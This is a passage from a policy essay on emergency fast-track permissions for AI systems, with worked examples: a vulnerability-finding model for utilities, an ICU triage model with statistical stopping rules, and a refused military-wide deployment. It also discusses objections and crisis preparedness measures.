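The agency should grant permission for 14 days to 30 named engineers, who may use the model only to find flaws in this software and draft repairs. Engineers should review each repair and install it at a few utilities first, since a bad repair could stop the pumps just as an attack could. Tests of the model's office skills can wait, and so can broad tests of its resistance to public misuse, as long as the public can't reach it. The agency may need to delay publishing its decision until utilities have installed the repairs, but it should set a deadline for publication.

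### A triage model in an epidemic

The health agency whose model predicts who will need intensive care also has a good case for a fast track, but only for using the model to flag patients who need extra attention. The agency should forbid using it to decide who can go home, because a model can be good at the first task and bad at the second, as the Epic Deterioration Index was.

Before starting, the agency should test the model on records from hospitals that did not supply its training data. Suppose it requires the model to catch at least 80% of the patients at risk in every age group, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. If the records include 100 patients over 70 who needed intensive care and the model catches 90, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%, and the model passes. If they include only 20 such patients and it catches 18, the estimate is still 90%, but the interval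 starts at about 68%. The agency would then need more records, or would have to exclude patients over 70 from the permission and say so clearly.

If the model passes, the agency can choose the first 20 of its 100 hospitals at random. It also needs a stopping threshold. Suppose 3% of the patients the model rated as low risk in the old records later needed intensive care. The monitor could pause the rollout if 25 or more of the first 500 patients it rates as low risk later need intensive care.

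With this threshold, the chance of a pause is about 1% if the true rate is still 3% and about 85% if it has doubled to 6%. The 20 hospitals might rate 80 patients a day as low risk, so with a week of follow-up the result would be available after about two weeks. A monitor who checks the total every day would raise more false alarms than one who checks once, and should set the threshold to account for that.

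The agency should therefore grant permission for 90 days, with the remaining tests due by day 21. If those tests reveal a serious fault, hospitals should stop using the model that day, even if doctors have come to like it.

### A general model for all military staff

A defence ministry wants to give a newly released general model to three million staff within days, arguing that rival powers are adopting AI quickly. Staff already have an older model that works reasonably well.

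The request fails nearly every entry condition. There is no dated emergency, the existing model is an alternative, and "all staff" and "any task" place no limit on use. Rare faults also matter at this scale. If each person uses the model ten times a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses will happen 300 times a day. Testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to rule out a rate that high.

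The ministry's request should be refused. The ministry can still test the model through its ordinary process, and the European Commission's benchmark of 20 business days would add only about a month. It can also apply for a narrower permission. If an enemy began exploiting a weakness in the old model this week, a patched replacement for the affected staff might well qualify. A translation tool for 500 people on an evacuation might well qualify too, if the old model handled the local language badly. Neither permission should extend to choosing targets.

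### Objections to a fast track

Exceptions tend to become routine, and courts may not prevent it. American agencies can skip public consultation on a new rule if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that courts have upheld this exception years after the emergency that prompted it, as with aviation rules that took away pilots' certificates on security grounds. Expiry dates help, but a determined government can keep renewing an exception. A second renewal should need the consent of a different body, such as a legislative committee. If an agency needs a third emergency permission in a year for the same kind of system, its ordinary tests are probably too slow, and the agency should fix them.

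Regulators also lack staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI must evaluate models before release, but developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline. If CAISI lacked the capacity to finish on time, models could be released without a completed evaluation. A fast track should instead require explicit approval before deployment. Because people could die while waiting for a slow official, an application still undecided after, say, 72 hours should go automatically to a named senior official.

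Narrow entry conditions would limit the number of applications, and outside testers could help assess them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But the developers will pay these auditors, and Srivastava's highest level of independence requires an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. For a fast track, the regulator should choose the tester, even if the developer pays.

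Strict rules may also lead people to use AI where evaluators can't see it. A doctor who can't get the triage model may paste patients' records into a public chatbot, and a developer who can't release a model may use it internally. A quick decision is the best answer for doctors because it leaves them little reason to go around the process. For developers, the rules have to cover internal use. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the Senate in September for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

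Two of the bills before Congress address this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would make large developers report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use. That seems more likely to work, because the evaluators may notice risks that a company has missed and so can't report.

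Expiry can hurt people who depend on a system. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging fallbacks in advance, warning customers and signing contracts that allow access to be restricted. In one of their scenarios, a developer limits how often people can use a model but exempts emergency services and energy companies it had approved beforehand. This works well when the danger is misuse by strangers, but it would be a bad solution if the model itself were giving emergency services wrong answers. Hospitals could instead keep their old early-warning score running alongside the new model, so that they can return to it the same day.

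### Preparing before a crisis

Many of these safeguards would be too slow if officials had to invent them during an emergency. *Artificial intelligence in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (Tzachor, Whittlestone and colleagues, June 2020) called for faster checks on AI, not fewer. CSER, the Cambridge research centre behind the work, gives three minimum requirements in its summary, *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020): a quick process for anticipating risks, checks that systems behave as intended, and continuing independent oversight. Heaven (2020) reports in *If AI is going to help us in a crisis* that Whittlestone also wanted technical expertise at every level of a system's development and use.

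*Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* also argues that ethical processes in a pandemic should be "accelerated, but not abandoned". It warns that otherwise side effects may outweigh the benefits and the public may lose trust. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warned that relaxed requirements could do harm long after the pandemic.

Tzachor and colleagues expected these checks to bring benefits sooner, because people would trust the technology more. That is plausible but hard to prove. The COVID-19 prediction models are better evidence for the checks. Wynants and colleagues could not recommend any of the early ones, so rushing them had helped doctors very little.

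*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) covers emergencies that AI causes, while Tzachor and colleagues wanted to use AI against one, but much of the preparation is the same. China's emergency law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and in February 2025 the national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues want developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level.

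They also suggest direct reporting channels to government, outside experts whom officials have vetted beforehand, and regular tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated incident. When something goes wrong, a company may need to suspend access, as Google did in February 2024 when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people. After an incident, investigators should look for causes without punishing the staff involved, so that people speak honestly.

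Voluntary promises are a weak basis for these safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so. The researchers therefore want China to make such frameworks mandatory.

The United States has begun to prepare some tests. Before President Trump's executive order of June 2026, one of his economic advisers floated licensing AI models much as the FDA approves medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. It also provided for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. If the benchmark already worked when an emergency came, testers would not have to spend time designing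 one.

The health agency could do much the same for hospitals in a quiet year. It could collect past records with known outcomes, agree with hospitals how to link them to death registers, and get ethical approval for a randomized rollout with the model's name left blank. It could negotiate contracts that let it freeze the model's version and switch the model off. Then it could test the whole process on flu patients during an ordinary winter, when a three-week delay would do less harm and staff would have time to fix what went wrong.
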